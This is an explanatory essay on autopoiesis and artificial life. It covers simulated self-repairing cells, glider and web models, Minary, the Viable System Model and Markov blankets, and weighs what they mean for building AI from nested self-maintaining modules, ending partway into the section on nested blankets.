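# Building life-like AI from nested self-maintaining modules: autopoiesis, artificial life and the evidence from machine learning

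## What autopoiesis means and what is being proposed

Autopoiesis (from the Greek for "self" and "making") is the organisation of a system that continually produces the components that produce it, and so maintains its own boundary. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the early 1970s to describe what all living things have in common, with the living cell as their main example. Froese, Weber and colleagues (2023) write in *From autopoiesis to self-optimization* that the theory has been influential in artificial life and research on the origins of life, but never connected productively with mainstream biology, arguably because researchers struggled to derive specific working hypotheses from it.

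Artificial life is a field that studies life by trying to build it. Its researchers use simulations, robots or chemicals, looking for systems that grow, heal, reproduce or evolve, and compare the results with organisms to find out which features of life on Earth any life would need. Some of them, along with some biologists and AI theorists, propose building life-like or intelligent machines on the same plan as animals, whose cells each maintain themselves inside a body that also maintains itself.

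### How a cell makes itself

In the 1960s, Maturana's medical students at the University of Chile kept asking him what appeared when life began and has stayed the same in every generation since. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. By 1969 he was describing living systems by the circular way in which they produce their own components. He and Varela disliked the phrase "circular organisation". According to a story reprinted in Whitaker's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (2003), Maturana came up with the replacement, "autopoiesis", while talking with a friend about Don Quixote's choice between the path of arms (praxis, action) and the path of letters (poiesis, production).

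English readers mostly know the definition from Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), which contains an essay they wrote in 1972. They define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components. Through their interactions, these components keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they also mark the machine off as a distinct thing in the space where they exist. Maturana and Varela chose the word "machine", which here does not imply metal or a designer, to make clear that relations among parts explain a living system without any vital force.

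In a cell, DNA takes part in specifying proteins. Many of these proteins are enzymes, which drive the reactions that make lipids, sugars, small molecules and more DNA. The small molecules in turn affect how fast the reactions run. Lipids and proteins assemble into the membrane, which holds everything else close enough together to keep reacting. If the membrane breaks, the contents drift apart until the chemistry stops. The membrane also depends on the chemistry, which replaces its molecules as they wear out. No single molecule controls the cell, not even DNA, which enzymes have to copy and repair.

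A thermostat keeps a temperature constant, whereas a cell keeps its own network of processes constant while the molecules that carry out those processes are replaced.

Maturana and Varela also claimed that autopoiesis is both necessary and sufficient for life, so that any physical system with this organisation is living. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) describes a computer simulation of a minimal case. *Life After Ashby* (Froese and Stewart, 2010) reports a growing consensus that the original concept is necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves out requirements that concern, among other things, a system's history and its interactions. An engineer who built a system that fully met the 1972 definition would therefore have made something alive according to Maturana and Varela, but many later theorists would grant only that it had one essential property of life.

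### Organisation and structure

Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation from its structure. Its organisation is the set of relations that makes it the kind of system it is. Its structure is the actual parts and relations among them in a particular case. A brass clock and a wooden clock have the same organisation but different structures. A cell is unusual because its structure must change constantly for its organisation to stay the same. If it loses that organisation, it disintegrates.

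The embryologist Paul Weiss had made a related point a few years earlier. He contrasted the coordinated chemical machinery of a cell with a random bag of the same compounds. The difference has to lie in how the compounds relate to each other.

This distinction matters for building artificial life because, if relations define a living system, other materials might carry the same relations. Maturana and Varela saw no reason in principle why people could not design a living system, and they complained that critics met every artificial candidate with a new requirement. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, agree that the framework fits artificial life, but only if the components can transform, break down and produce one another, as molecules can. Fixed parts that only change state, like the switches in a calculating machine, do not meet that condition.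 Whether software can meet it remains in dispute.

### Machines that make something else

Maturana and Varela used the term allopoietic for systems whose operation produces something other than themselves. The usual example is a car factory, which produces cars. They also discussed the car, whose running engine produces none of the car's parts. A crystal is not autopoietic either, but for a different reason. Its organisation is a spatial arrangement of components, which lasts without any continuing production.

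They concluded, surprisingly, that an autopoietic machine has no inputs or outputs. Outside events disturb it, and it either compensates through internal changes or falls apart. An observer can still describe the disturbances as inputs and the compensations as outputs, which is sensible for many purposes but leaves out the self-production. They also allowed that an autopoietic machine can serve as an allopoietic component of a larger system without any change in its own organisation. A yeast cell in a brewery goes on making itself while the brewer uses it to turn sugar into alcohol. Much of the proposal for AI depends on this possibility.

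Today's neural networks are allopoietic on any ordinary reading. A neural network is a mathematical function containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Developers choose one objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a loss L that measures how badly the network does at it. They then apply gradient descent. For each weight w, a program calculates how L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

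w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this update over enormous numbers of examples. Adjusting all the parameters together on one objective is called end-to-end training. Working out how much each part contributed to the result is called credit assignment, and the derivative ∂L/∂w measures that contribution. Developers usually freeze the weights after training, so the network computes outputs from inputs without changing its weights until somebody trains it again.

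Running the network produces text or images, while a separate training program produced its weights. A file of weights also survives on a disk with nothing running, so it lasts more as a crystal does than as a cell does. The whole method also rests on describing a system by its inputs and outputs, which Maturana and Varela thought missed the point of living things.

### Closure, and why Maturana refused "self-organisation"

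A system has organisational closure when other processes in the system sustain every process that it needs to continue. Closure in this sense does not mean isolation. Bich and Arnellos credit the psychologist Jean Piaget with one of the first explicit definitions, and his 1967 scheme shows how a system can be closed and open at once:

(A × A′) → (B × B′) → … → (Z × Z′) → (A × A′)

The letters A to Z stand for parts of the organism, and the primed letters for what each part needs to maintain itself. At every step the organism takes in matter or energy from outside, so it is open. The last step restores the first part, so the steps form a closed loop.

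Varela made closure central to his work in the late 1970s and applied it to more than autopoietic systems. In his usage, the processes of a closed system depend on one another recursively and together make it a recognisable whole. An autopoietic system does this by producing its own components. Whitaker records that Varela thought it far-fetched to say that a firm or a conversation produces components, but was willing to call both closed, with instructions and linguistic agreement taking the place of a cell's chemistry.

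Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) use "closure" more strictly. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, they count at least seven related notions of closure and complain that people often confuse it with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and self-organisation. They reserve the word for the circular causation by which living beings produce the conditions of their own existence, and they deny that an algorithm can fully capture this causation. The confusion with feedback matters most for AI because feedback is so common in engineering. A thermostat's output affects its input, but that loop doesn't make or repair the thermostat. Similarly, in gradient descent a network's errors change its weights, but people have to keep the computer and the training program running.

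Self-organisation is global order that arises from local interactions, without any part containing a plan of the whole. For example, a thin layer of oil heated from below can settle into a regular pattern of circulating cells. The pattern depends on heat that the oil does nothing to maintain, so self-organisation does not imply self-maintenance.

Maturana avoided the term for a different reason. "Self-organised" suggests that a self does the organising, whereas in his view the self arises from the organisation. According to notes on his comments, quoted by Whitaker, he preferred "spontaneous organization". The systems theorist John Mingers adds that, in the theory's own terms, a system keeps its organisation for as long as it keeps its identity, so what people call self-organisation must be a change of structure. Varela was less strict, and in 1978 he and Joseph Goguen presented closure as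 the mechanism of self-organisation, by which they meant the spontaneous assembly of components into a stable whole with new properties.

### Three kinds of part

The proposal for AI concerns the parts of a machine. Modules, autonomous units and cells are different kinds of part, and evidence about one kind does not carry over to another, but the proposal's supporters and critics often use the three terms interchangeably.

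A module is a part of a system whose components interact strongly with one another but with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. In a car's gearbox, for example, the gears act on one another constantly but connect to the rest of the car mainly through a couple of shafts and a lever. When the gearbox wears out, a mechanic replaces it.

A self-maintaining unit is a module whose own activity keeps it in existence. The pilot light in an old gas boiler is close to one. The flame heats a small sensor, the sensor's current holds a valve open, and the valve feeds gas to the flame. If the flame goes out, the valve shuts. The flame keeps itself burning, but it doesn't make the sensor or the valve, so a fitter has to replace those.

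An autopoietic unit is a self-maintaining unit that also produces its own components. A bacterium, for example, builds its own enzymes and membrane.

By these standards, a block of neurons that specialises in one job inside a trained network is at most a module. The network may depend on the block, but the block does nothing to maintain itself.

### The proposal, taken apart

With these terms the proposal divides into claims that can be true or false separately.

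The first claim is that the parts of an intelligent or life-like system should be bounded modules with narrow interfaces. This is the most familiar claim to engineers, who have long built systems this way, and a person can accept it without any interest in biology. The second is that the parts should maintain themselves. This is far more demanding, because each part must be able to detect and repair its own damage and must have some variable on which its survival depends. The third is that the parts should be nested, forming a larger unit of the same kind while remaining units themselves, as cells do in an animal.

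A system can be bounded, self-maintaining or nested without being all three. A gearbox is bounded but does not maintain itself. A free-living bacterium maintains itself but is not part of a larger organism. Computer programs contain routines within routines, but those routines are not self-maintaining. An experiment that shows an advantage for bounded parts is therefore not evidence for the other claims. The full proposal needs evidence for each claim, and preferably for the combination.

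The builder's goal also matters. Someone who wants a life-like system will look for growth, repair after damage, and persistence as its parts are replaced, while someone who wants an intelligent system will look for success on difficult and unfamiliar problems. For Maturana these aims were hardly separate, since he held that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and on that view a bacterium is already a cognitive system. In the everyday sense of intelligence, however, a system can meet either aim without the other. A bacterium maintains itself well but cannot do algebra, while a neural network trained end to end can write software and prove theorems but does nothing to maintain itself.

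Because of the second case, anyone who recommends self-maintaining parts as a route to intelligence has to show some further advantage, since much of what people call intelligent work evidently does not require them. For example, a machine built from such parts might adapt where a trained network fails, or have goals of its own.

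## How a simulated cell makes and repairs its own boundary

Maturana and Varela tried out their definition of autopoiesis on a computer soon after writing it. With Ricardo Uribe, they wrote a program in which particles drift about a grid and sometimes form a small closed cell that replaces worn-out pieces of its own wall. No part of the program holds a plan of the cell or checks whether the wall is whole, because each particle responds only to the squares around it. They published the model in 1974 as a minimal case of autopoiesis, and it is small enough to follow particle by particle.

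### The grid and its rules

Each square of the grid holds a substrate particle (the raw material), a catalyst, a link (a potential piece of wall) or nothing, in which case the modellers call it a hole. The edges of the grid wrap around, so a particle that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, describes the rules in a version that the engineer Barry McMullin wrote in 1997:

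- Particles move by swapping places with a randomly chosen neighbour. A link stops moving as soon as it has a bond.
- A catalyst beside two substrate particles turns them into one link and comes out unchanged (C + 2S → C + L). One of the two squares becomes a hole.
- Neighbouring links bond spontaneously. A link can have at most two bonds, so links join into chains but never into branches.
- Any link can decay at random. It turns back into substrate and its bonds disappear.
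- A link can absorb a substrate particle from one side and release it into a hole on another. Catalysts and other links cannot get through.

Suppose a single catalyst starts in a grid full of substrate. It turns nearby substrate into links, which bond into chains. Eventually a chain may close into a loop around the catalyst. The loop traps the catalyst and the free links it keeps making, but still lets substrate in. Each reaction inside leaves a hole that incoming substrate can fill, so the cell takes in raw material as it uses it up.

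The wall depends on the catalyst because its links decay and only the catalyst makes new ones. Without the wall, the catalyst could still make links, but they would drift away before they could repair anything.

### One break and one repair

The diagram below shows an invented cell at four moments. L is a link in the wall, f a free link, s substrate, h a hole and C the catalyst. Diagonal squares count as neighbours.

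```
 1. whole     2. broken    3. closed    4. restocked
 L L L L L    L L s L L    L L L L L    L L L L L
 L f h s L    L f s s L    L s s s L    L s f h L
 L s C s L    L s C s L    L s C s L    L s C s L
 L s f h L    L s f h L    L s f h L    L s f h L
 L L L L L    L L L L L    L L L L L    L L L L L
```

First, the middle link of the top row decays into two substrate particles. One stays in the gap and the other drops into the hole below. The links on either side of the gap now have only one bond each, but a link with even one bond cannot move, so the broken wall keeps its shape.

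Then the free link at the upper left happens to swap places with the substrate on its right, and next with the substrate in the gap. There it touches both broken ends and bonds to them, closing the wall.

Finally, the catalyst turns two substrate particles, one above it and one to its upper right, into a new free link and a hole. The wall now contains a different link, and the interior again has two free links, two holes and four substrate particles, as it did at the start.

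The gap closed because free links inside the cell were moving at random and one reached it in time. The catalyst could have drifted out first, or a second link could have decayed and widened the hole. Von Kamp notes that nobody can predict whether a particular gap will close. The high concentration of free links inside gives each repair a good chance of succeeding, so the cell typically lasts for a while before it falls apart.

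### The rule missing from the published model

The repair in the diagram depends on a rule that the 1974 paper left out. In *Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin (1997) reviewed the published algorithm in order to reimplement it, and found significant discrepancies between its description and the published results. Varela allowed McMullin to publish some old documentation and FORTRAN IV source code. The code contained an interaction that no description of the model had mentioned in 23 years.

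McMullin and Varela (1997) rebuilt the model with a rule they called chain-based bond inhibition: a free link cannot bond while a link that already has two bonds is next to it. With this rule, cells formed spontaneously and persisted, and they judged the rule critical to that result.

In the cell in the diagram, all eight squares around the catalyst touch the wall, and every link in an unbroken wall already has two bonds. Free links inside therefore cannot bond to anything, so they stay mobile.

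Without the rule, two free links that met would bond and stop moving. The catalyst would keep making links, which would also bond to their neighbours, until the interior filled up with short, stuck chains. When the wall broke, probably none of the links inside would be able to reach the gap, and the catalyst would eventually drift out through it.

A link that moves into a gap touches only the two broken ends. Each end has lost a bond, so the inhibition no longer applies and the link can bond. The rule therefore keeps a supply of loose links available to repair breaks in the wall, although it contains no condition about gaps or repair.

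This suggests that having parts that produce one another in a circle is not enough for a system to repair itself, although readers might infer otherwise from the 1974 paper. The published rules already had that circle, but repair also required a way to keep new links unused until they were needed to repair the wall, and the programmers had written one in by hand. McMullin and Varela also concluded that researchers should publish a simulation's complete software as well as a summary of its results.

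### Whether the cell fits the definition

Varela and colleagues gave a six-point key for recognising an autopoietic system. In von Kamp's summary, the system must have an identifiable boundary, consist of distinct components and work mechanistically. Its boundary must hold together through the components' interactions, and the system must produce both the boundary components and all its other components.

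The catalyst is a problem for the last requirement. It is essential to the cell, but nothing in the cell makes it. The 1974 key includes an exception for permanent elements that help produce the others. Von Kamp objects that this exception contradicts the circular production at the centre of the definition.

Another difficulty is that if an autopoietic system must have a boundary, a cell with a hole in its wall is not autopoietic until the hole closes. Within the model, a broken wall is only an open chain, because its two broken ends do not interact, though an observer can easily see the gap as a brief fault in a lasting wall. Von Kamp therefore denies that the original cells are autopoietic. The thesis then describes an extended model whose cells have flexible walls, make their own catalysts, repair themselves differently, and grow and divide. Von Kamp accepts these cells as autopoietic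 but finds that autopoiesis alone does not give a system much autonomy.

*Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* (McMullin, 2000) compares autopoiesis with collective autocatalysis, in which the members of a set of chemicals speed up one another's production so that the set as a whole makes more of itself. McMullin roughly defines autopoiesis as collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation, meaning that the network also makes whatever keeps it apart from other networks of the same kind. According to von Kamp, the 1974 cells also fall short on spatial individuation, because two cells side by side would tend to merge.

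None of this changes how the repair works, though it does mean that the best-known model of autopoiesis probably isn't a full example of it. (Whether any simulated cell really produces itself, or only depicts something that would, is a separate dispute.)

### What thirty years of models had achieved

In a 2004 review, *30 Years of Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin called the idea very fruitful but listed mostly unfinished work. Researchers still had to connect detailed models with coarse ones, and both with laboratory chemistry. Nobody had shown substantial Darwinian evolution among lineages of simulated autopoietic individuals. McMullin also wanted a particle-level model of the chemoton, the chemist Tibor Gánti's scheme for a minimal cell that couples a metabolism, a membrane and a molecule carrying hereditary information.

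Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, reports McMullin's view that the undocumented change to the 1974 model neither invalidates it nor shows that computers cannot realise autopoiesis. Stepney's own test for life in a computer requires autopoiesis, agency (acting on goals the system sets itself) and open-ended adaptation. Researchers have made progress on separate mechanisms, but nobody has yet built a virtual system that meets all three requirements.

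The 1974 cell shows no adaptation. Its only memory is the current arrangement of its particles, and its rules never change. Given the same arrangement, a cell that has closed fifty gaps is no more likely to close the next one than a cell that has closed none. In some later variants, the wall flows like an amoeba's and the cell moves towards higher concentrations of substrate, but this simple behaviour still only helps the cell persist. For the AI proposal, the model supports the claim that a part can maintain itself through local rules, but it gives no reason to expect that such a part will learn or solve problems.

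### Gliders as minimal individuals

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer looked for a simpler example still in the Game of Life, where one can work out every possible case. Devised by the mathematician John Conway, it is a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell updates by the same rule from the states of its neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, an empty cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell ends up empty. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that changes shape at each step and, after four steps, returns to its original shape one square away diagonally.

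In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), Beer analysed the glider in autopoietic terms, treating the rule of the game as physics and the changes it causes in small patches of the grid as chemical reactions. In a glider, these reactions produce the live and empty cells whose reactions produce the next glider. The empty cells around the five live ones count as part of the glider and form its boundary. The whole glider covers 22 squares and has 16 possible configurations, because each of its two shapes has a left-handed and a right-handed form, and each form can point in four directions.

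This precision allowed Beer to treat the origin of autopoietic individuals as a matter of counting. In a random grid where each cell is live with probability p, the expected density of gliders is

g₀(p) = 16 p⁵ (1 − p)¹⁷

because each of the 16 configurations needs five live cells and seventeen empty ones. The density is highest when p is 5/22, or about 0.23. Even then, a grid of 10,000 squares contains only about one glider by chance.

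Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, then followed what happens after the start. He ran thousands of random 100 × 100 grids for each value of p and tracked the gliders with a simple piece of bookkeeping:

gliders now = gliders before + gliders created − gliders destroyed

The surrounding live cells destroyed almost all the initial gliders in the first step. Nearly every glider on the grid after that step had formed from a patch that had not contained one. Beer counted more than 40 billion 7 × 7 patches that become or remain a glider in one step.

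For starting densities between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders rose quickly to a peak around step 60, then fell towards zero over several thousand steps. A few gliders persisted indefinitely, but only in two narrow bands near the low and high ends of that range.

Self-producing individuals appear readily from disorder in this small universe, but most don't last. Beer presents the glider as a toy model for sharpening ideas about the origin of life and does not treat the numbers as estimates for chemistry. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025), a thesis that Beer supervised, continues this line of work.

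The glider is weaker evidence for self-maintenance than the 1974 cell. The rule recomputes all of its squares at every step, but a glider that meets debris usually breaks up, because it has no spare parts and no way to restore its shape. A motionless 2 × 2 block of live cells also regenerates itself at every step, in the sense that each live cell has three live neighbours. A definition that includes such patterns is easy to meet, so an engineer cannot infer much about a system's useful robustness from it.

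### Cells without walls

All the models described so far give the individual a spatial boundary. In *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, Kliska and Nehaniv (2024) asked whether an autopoietic system needs one. They simulated particles in three-dimensional space that link up into branching webs, loosely inspired by dendrites, the branched extensions of nerve cells. Every particle in a web touches the surrounding fluid, so the web has no enclosed interior.

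There are three types of particle, of which alphas are food. Gammas can form up to four bonds and turn pairs of alphas into betas, which can form up to two bonds. A gamma can also use up two betas bonded to it and split into two gammas, so the web can make gammas, whereas the 1974 web could not make its catalyst. Betas and gammas both decay back into food. Kliska and Nehaniv counted any set of bonded particles with at least one gamma as one individual, and they coloured particles red or blue to trace which web had made them.

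The simulation began with a full set of reactions. Webs could pick up loose betas that other webs had made, and could fuse when they touched. Fused webs had more bonds, which made their particles decay less often, and nearly all the material ended up in one huge web. The system was successful as an autocatalytic system, but the webs kept mixing, so they did not form a population of individuals.

The researchers then blocked reactions one at a time. In the last version, a web incorporated only parts it had made itself, and separate individuals persisted side by side. The "opportunity cost" in the title is that a web could no longer scavenge finished parts and had to wait for them to decay into food before building its own.

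McMullin's account helps explain why these webs might qualify as autopoietic. A wall keeps a cell's chemistry concentrated and distinct from its neighbours'. In the webs, bonds hold the chemistry together and selective incorporation keeps it distinct, so the webs don't need a wall. Someone who takes the 1974 key literally could still object that the webs lack an identifiable boundary, though the limits of the bonded network might count as one.

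The result matters for AI because software parts rarely have a spatial edge. If a rule about what a part may incorporate can replace a membrane, a program could in principle contain individuals too. However, Kliska and Nehaniv chose the reactions and tuned their probabilities by hand, so the experiment shows that individuals without walls are possible but not that they would arise unaided. In their simulation, the mixed web did better than the separate individuals.

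### Minary and a looser definition

Connor and Defant (2026) move much further from chemistry in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*. They present Minary, a set of rules for updating numbers, as a candidate for the first formally provable autopoietic building block for computing, and as an alternative to neural networks, which they class as allopoietic.

Minary works like a panel of judges scoring topics. Judge i has a fixed competency for topic j, a number Cᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. In each round the program picks k of the m topics at random and draws a random signal x for each. The judge's response on a topic is

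x − Cᵢⱼ + Δᵢⱼ

where Δᵢⱼ is an adjustment carried over from earlier rounds. The program averages each judge's responses over the chosen topics and subtracts the result from the panel's average, then moves the adjustments for those topics a small step towards that difference.

Suppose two judges have competencies of 0.9 and 0.5 on every topic, and every topic is active in every round. If the average signal is x, their first responses average x − 0.9 and x − 0.5, and the panel's average is x − 0.7. Subtracting each judge's average from the panel's gives differences of +0.2 and −0.2, whatever x is. The adjustments grow until they reach +0.1 and −0.1. The responses then average x − 0.8 and x − 0.6, so the differences are also +0.1 and −0.1, and the adjustments stop changing. The gap between the judges' average responses has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2.

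Connor and Defant prove the general case. When the active topics vary at random, the adjustments keep fluctuating, but their probability distribution settles into a single stable form whatever the starting values. Their long-run average is

(½ − η)(C̄ᵢ − C̄) + η(Cᵢⱼ − C̄ⱼ), with η = (m − k) / (k(m − 1) + m − k)

Here C̄ᵢ is the judge's average competency, C̄ⱼ is the panel's average on the topic and C̄ is the average of all competencies. In the example, k = m, so η is zero and the formula gives half of 0.9 − 0.7, which is 0.1.

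The theorem establishes convergence. The claim that the system is autopoietic rests on a separate argument, which reduces the definition to two conditions, that a system continuously regenerates its own structure and that it responds to its environment. Minary regenerates only a table of adjustments. The judges, their competencies and the update rule come from outside and never decay, so nothing has to produce them, and there is no boundary to maintain. Minary therefore fails the 1974 key's criterion on the production of components. It is a stable feedback process, which Rubin and colleagues warned people not to confuse with closure.

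The proof also shows a limitation that matters more for AI. The signals cancel out of the adjustments completely. Connor and Defant welcome this as a closed, self-referential learning loop, but it means that the signals can never affect what the system stores. Two copies of Minary with the same competencies would settle to the same distribution even if they were fed completely different signals.

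### Measuring autopoiesis

These disputes all turn on whether a system is autopoietic, yes or no. Gershenson (2015), in *Requisite variety, autopoiesis, and self-organization*, proposed measuring it by degree instead. The proposal draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a system can keep itself stable only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. The measure compares the complexity of the system with that of its environment:

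A = C(system) / C(environment)

A value above 1 means that the system is more complex than its surroundings. Complexity is C = 4E(1 − E), where E is the information in a series of observations on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (completely random). C is therefore highest halfway between rigid order and randomness.

Suppose a heater is on 11% of the time, a window in the same room is open 30% of the time, and each is a random series with no pattern over time. The heater then has an E of about 0.5 and a C of about 1, while the window has an E of about 0.88 and a C of about 0.42. The ratio of the heater's C to the window's is about 2.4, so the heater scores well above its environment even though it makes none of its own parts.

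Gershenson's aim was partly practical. Self-organising designs can adapt to changing problems more efficiently than traditional techniques, and the measure gives designers something to increase. The ratio could be a useful guide to how well a system might cope with change, but it does not detect self-production. It also depends on what the observer records. If the window were open exactly half the time, its series would be completely random, C(environment) would fall to zero and the ratio would be undefined. If the observer recorded the room's temperature instead of the window, the score would probably change even though the heater was the same.

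## How self-maintaining units can form a larger self-maintaining unit

The simulated cells described so far are all single units, so none of them is nested as an animal's cells are. A machine on the animal plan would need some way of getting from many small units to one large one, and putting them side by side is not enough, since a jar of bacteria is not an animal. (Whether nesting also brings intelligence, as Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, propose, is a separate claim.)

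### From coupling to a new unit

In Maturana and Varela's account, two units are coupled when each one's behaviour depends on the other's and both keep their identity while they change. Two cells that fuse are not coupled, because the original cells no longer exist, though fusion may create a new unit. Cells can become so closely coupled that each one's surroundings consist mainly of its neighbours, and each then maintains itself under conditions that the others set.

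Even close coupling does not make the group autopoietic. By Maturana and Varela's test, a shoal of fish is not a living thing, though an observer might take it for one because it lasts only while its fish stay alive. The relations that make it a shoal concern position and movement, and the fish produce themselves rather than being produced by the shoal.

A composite is autopoietic in its own right only if its parts make components that regenerate the relations holding it together as a unit. These components need not be the parts themselves, so a body could qualify by producing the connective tissue and signalling molecules that its cells depend on, even if it never produced a new cell. Maturana and Varela call a composite a higher-order autopoietic system when its own autopoiesis entails that of its parts. On this account, an animal is a second-order autopoietic system.

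They also argue that such systems are to be expected. A composite lasts longer if the coupling between its parts is stable, and the coupling is most stable when the composite itself maintains it, which makes the composite autopoietic. They therefore see a constant selection pressure towards higher-order autopoietic systems, visible in multicellular life and perhaps in the eukaryotic cell (the complex type found in animals, plants and fungi). Once the composite reproduces, even through a single cell, the evolution of the parts becomes subordinate to the evolution of the whole.

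The argument explains why a higher-order unit would last once it existed, but explains little about how one forms. It also relies on selection, so linking a thousand self-maintaining programs creates no pressure towards a larger unit unless groups of them compete in some way.

### Parts that serve the whole

A liver cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, and it also makes albumin, a protein it releases into the blood. Like the yeast in a brewery, the cell is autopoietic when viewed on its own and allopoietic when viewed in terms of its function in the body.

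Maturana and Varela accept this awkward result and attribute it to the observer, insisting that an "allopoietic role" belongs entirely to the description.

This causes a problem one level up, because they also say that a composite becomes a second-order unit when its parts' autopoiesis conforms to allopoietic roles that together define an autopoietic system. If the roles exist only in a description, it is hard to see how they could create a real unit. A defender can reply that the description picks out real production, since the liver cell releases albumin whether or not anyone calls that its role. This seems right, but deciding whether a composite is autopoietic still requires listing what each part supplies to the others. Such a list describes the parts by their inputs and outputs, which the theory was meant to avoid.

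The definition also does not guarantee that a part's self-maintenance will be compatible with its work for the whole. A cancer cell, for example, maintains itself well but harms the body it belongs to.

### Whether an animal is itself autopoietic

Maturana and Varela's 1972 essay presents multicellular organisms as second-order autopoietic systems that have evolved. Their 1987 book *The Tree of Knowledge* describes such organisms as having closure but leaves open whether they are autopoietic as wholes.

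A body can be seen as a second-order self-maintaining system, made of smaller self-maintaining units, because it renews its own skin and blood, and its cells soon die if removed from it. The case against this view depends on what the body's components are. If they are cells, new ones come from the division of old ones, and it is unclear what the body produces beyond what its cells produce. If they are molecules, the animal may be one large first-order system with internal compartments, and the idea of a second order adds nothing. Renewal also doesn't extend to every cell, since most neurons in the cerebral cortex are as old as the person, although the molecules inside them are replaced.

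Varela's *Patterns of Life* (1997) describes an organism as having several identities, each arising from its own kind of closure. A cell's identity comes from chemistry that produces a bounded thing. An animal's "cognitive self" comes from its nervous system, which links the senses to the muscles in a loop where movement alters what the senses receive, and that in turn alters movement. Groups of neurons keep certain correlations between sensing and moving steady, so the animal behaves as one mobile body. This loop produces behaviour, and its unity does not depend on a membrane. Varela places these two selves in a "closure galaxy" that includes other levels and mechanisms.

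When he moves from the cell to the nervous system, however, Varela says that he will "expeditiously assume" the identity of a multicellular organism. He calls this identity distinctly different from that of a minimal autopoietic unit, though the organism also marks itself off from its surroundings. Varela was writing about cognition and did not need to explain how cells form a body, but the proposal for AI needs that explanation most.

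Varela's view also loosens the idea of nesting, because if each level has its own kind of closure, the larger unit need not be the same kind as its parts. A robot whose sensors and motors form a closed loop might then have something like a cognitive self, even though a factory made all its parts. Varela pointed with approval to Rodney Brooks's robots, which ran several simple behaviours in parallel with no central controller. This weaker version of nesting is far easier to build, and it drops the requirement that the parts maintain themselves.

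### The Viable System Model

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, made nesting a design rule. In the early 1970s, while working in Santiago on a computer network to help run Chile's nationalised industries, he wrote a preface to Maturana and Varela's essay. In it he argued that human societies are also autopoietic, which is doubtful by the test of production, as it is for the shoal.

Stafford Beer's Viable System Model, set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books, lists five functions that any organisation needs to survive. Operating units do the work. A coordinating function stops them from getting in one another's way, a managing function shares out resources, a fourth function monitors the outside world and looks ahead, and a fifth decides the organisation's purpose. Each operating unit must itself be a viable system with all five functions. In a company, every division,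 and every plant within a division, should be able to survive as a business.

Beer held that every viable system contains viable systems and is itself part of one. Taken literally, this rule has no bottom level, since even a cell would have to contain something viable. In practice, a consultant picks the levels that matter. Support for Beer's model comes mainly from its use in diagnosing organisations. This use shows that people can describe and arrange firms in this way, which is much weaker evidence than units forming such a structure by themselves.

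### Markov blankets

Beer and Maturana relied on an observer to say where one unit stops and the next begins. Over the last fifteen years, some neuroscientists have tried to find that boundary using an idea from statistics.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes a system's internal states statistically independent of external states once somebody knows the values in the set. With μ for the internal states, η for the external ones and b for the blanket, the condition is

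p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for networks of probable causes. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain it with a burglar alarm. Movement in the house or a power surge can set off the alarm. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears it, but his tinnitus sometimes leads him to phone when it is silent. Once we know whether the alarm rang and whether John's tinnitus is bad, nothing else in the network helps predict his call, so those two variables are the call's Markov blanket.

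In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, the power surge is in the movement's blanket, although neither influences the other, because if the alarm has rung, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) gives a numerical example with three variables. If you change its 1s to −1s, it describes three beads in a row between two walls, with springs joining each bead to its neighbours and heat jiggling them all. The table below is the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero in it means that two beads have no direct link.

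```
           outer   middle   inner
 outer       2      −1        0
 middle     −1       2       −1
 inner       0      −1        2
```

The outer and inner beads still move together to some extent, with a correlation of 1/3. If the inner bead is 3 units to the right of its resting place, the best guess for the outer bead is 1 unit to the right. But once the middle bead's position is known, the inner bead's position no longer affects the best guess for the outer bead, which makes the middle bead the blanket. If the middle bead is 1 unit to the right, the best guess for the outer bead is 0.5 units to the right, halfway between the middle bead's displacement and the wall's displacement of zero.

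The average position of the inner bead, given the middle one, is also 0.5. So for any position of the middle bead, the average inner position matches the average outer position. Da Costa and colleagues call this kind of correspondence a synchronisation map, and it is the basis for saying that a system's internal states appear to infer what is outside. The idea is part of the free energy principle, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes anything that persists behind a blanket as if it were making inferences about its surroundings. The theory divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence. For a bacterium, the sensory states might be its membrane and the active states the protein filaments beneath.

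### Blankets within blankets

Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, argue that the same structure repeats from cells to organs to organisms and beyond. Their procedure comes from a method in physics for moving between scales. A modeller sorts variables into small units, each with an interior and a blanket, then discards the interiors because units affect one another only through their blankets. The modeller then replaces the remaining blanket variables with a few slowly changing averages, which become the variables of the next level, and repeats the procedure there.

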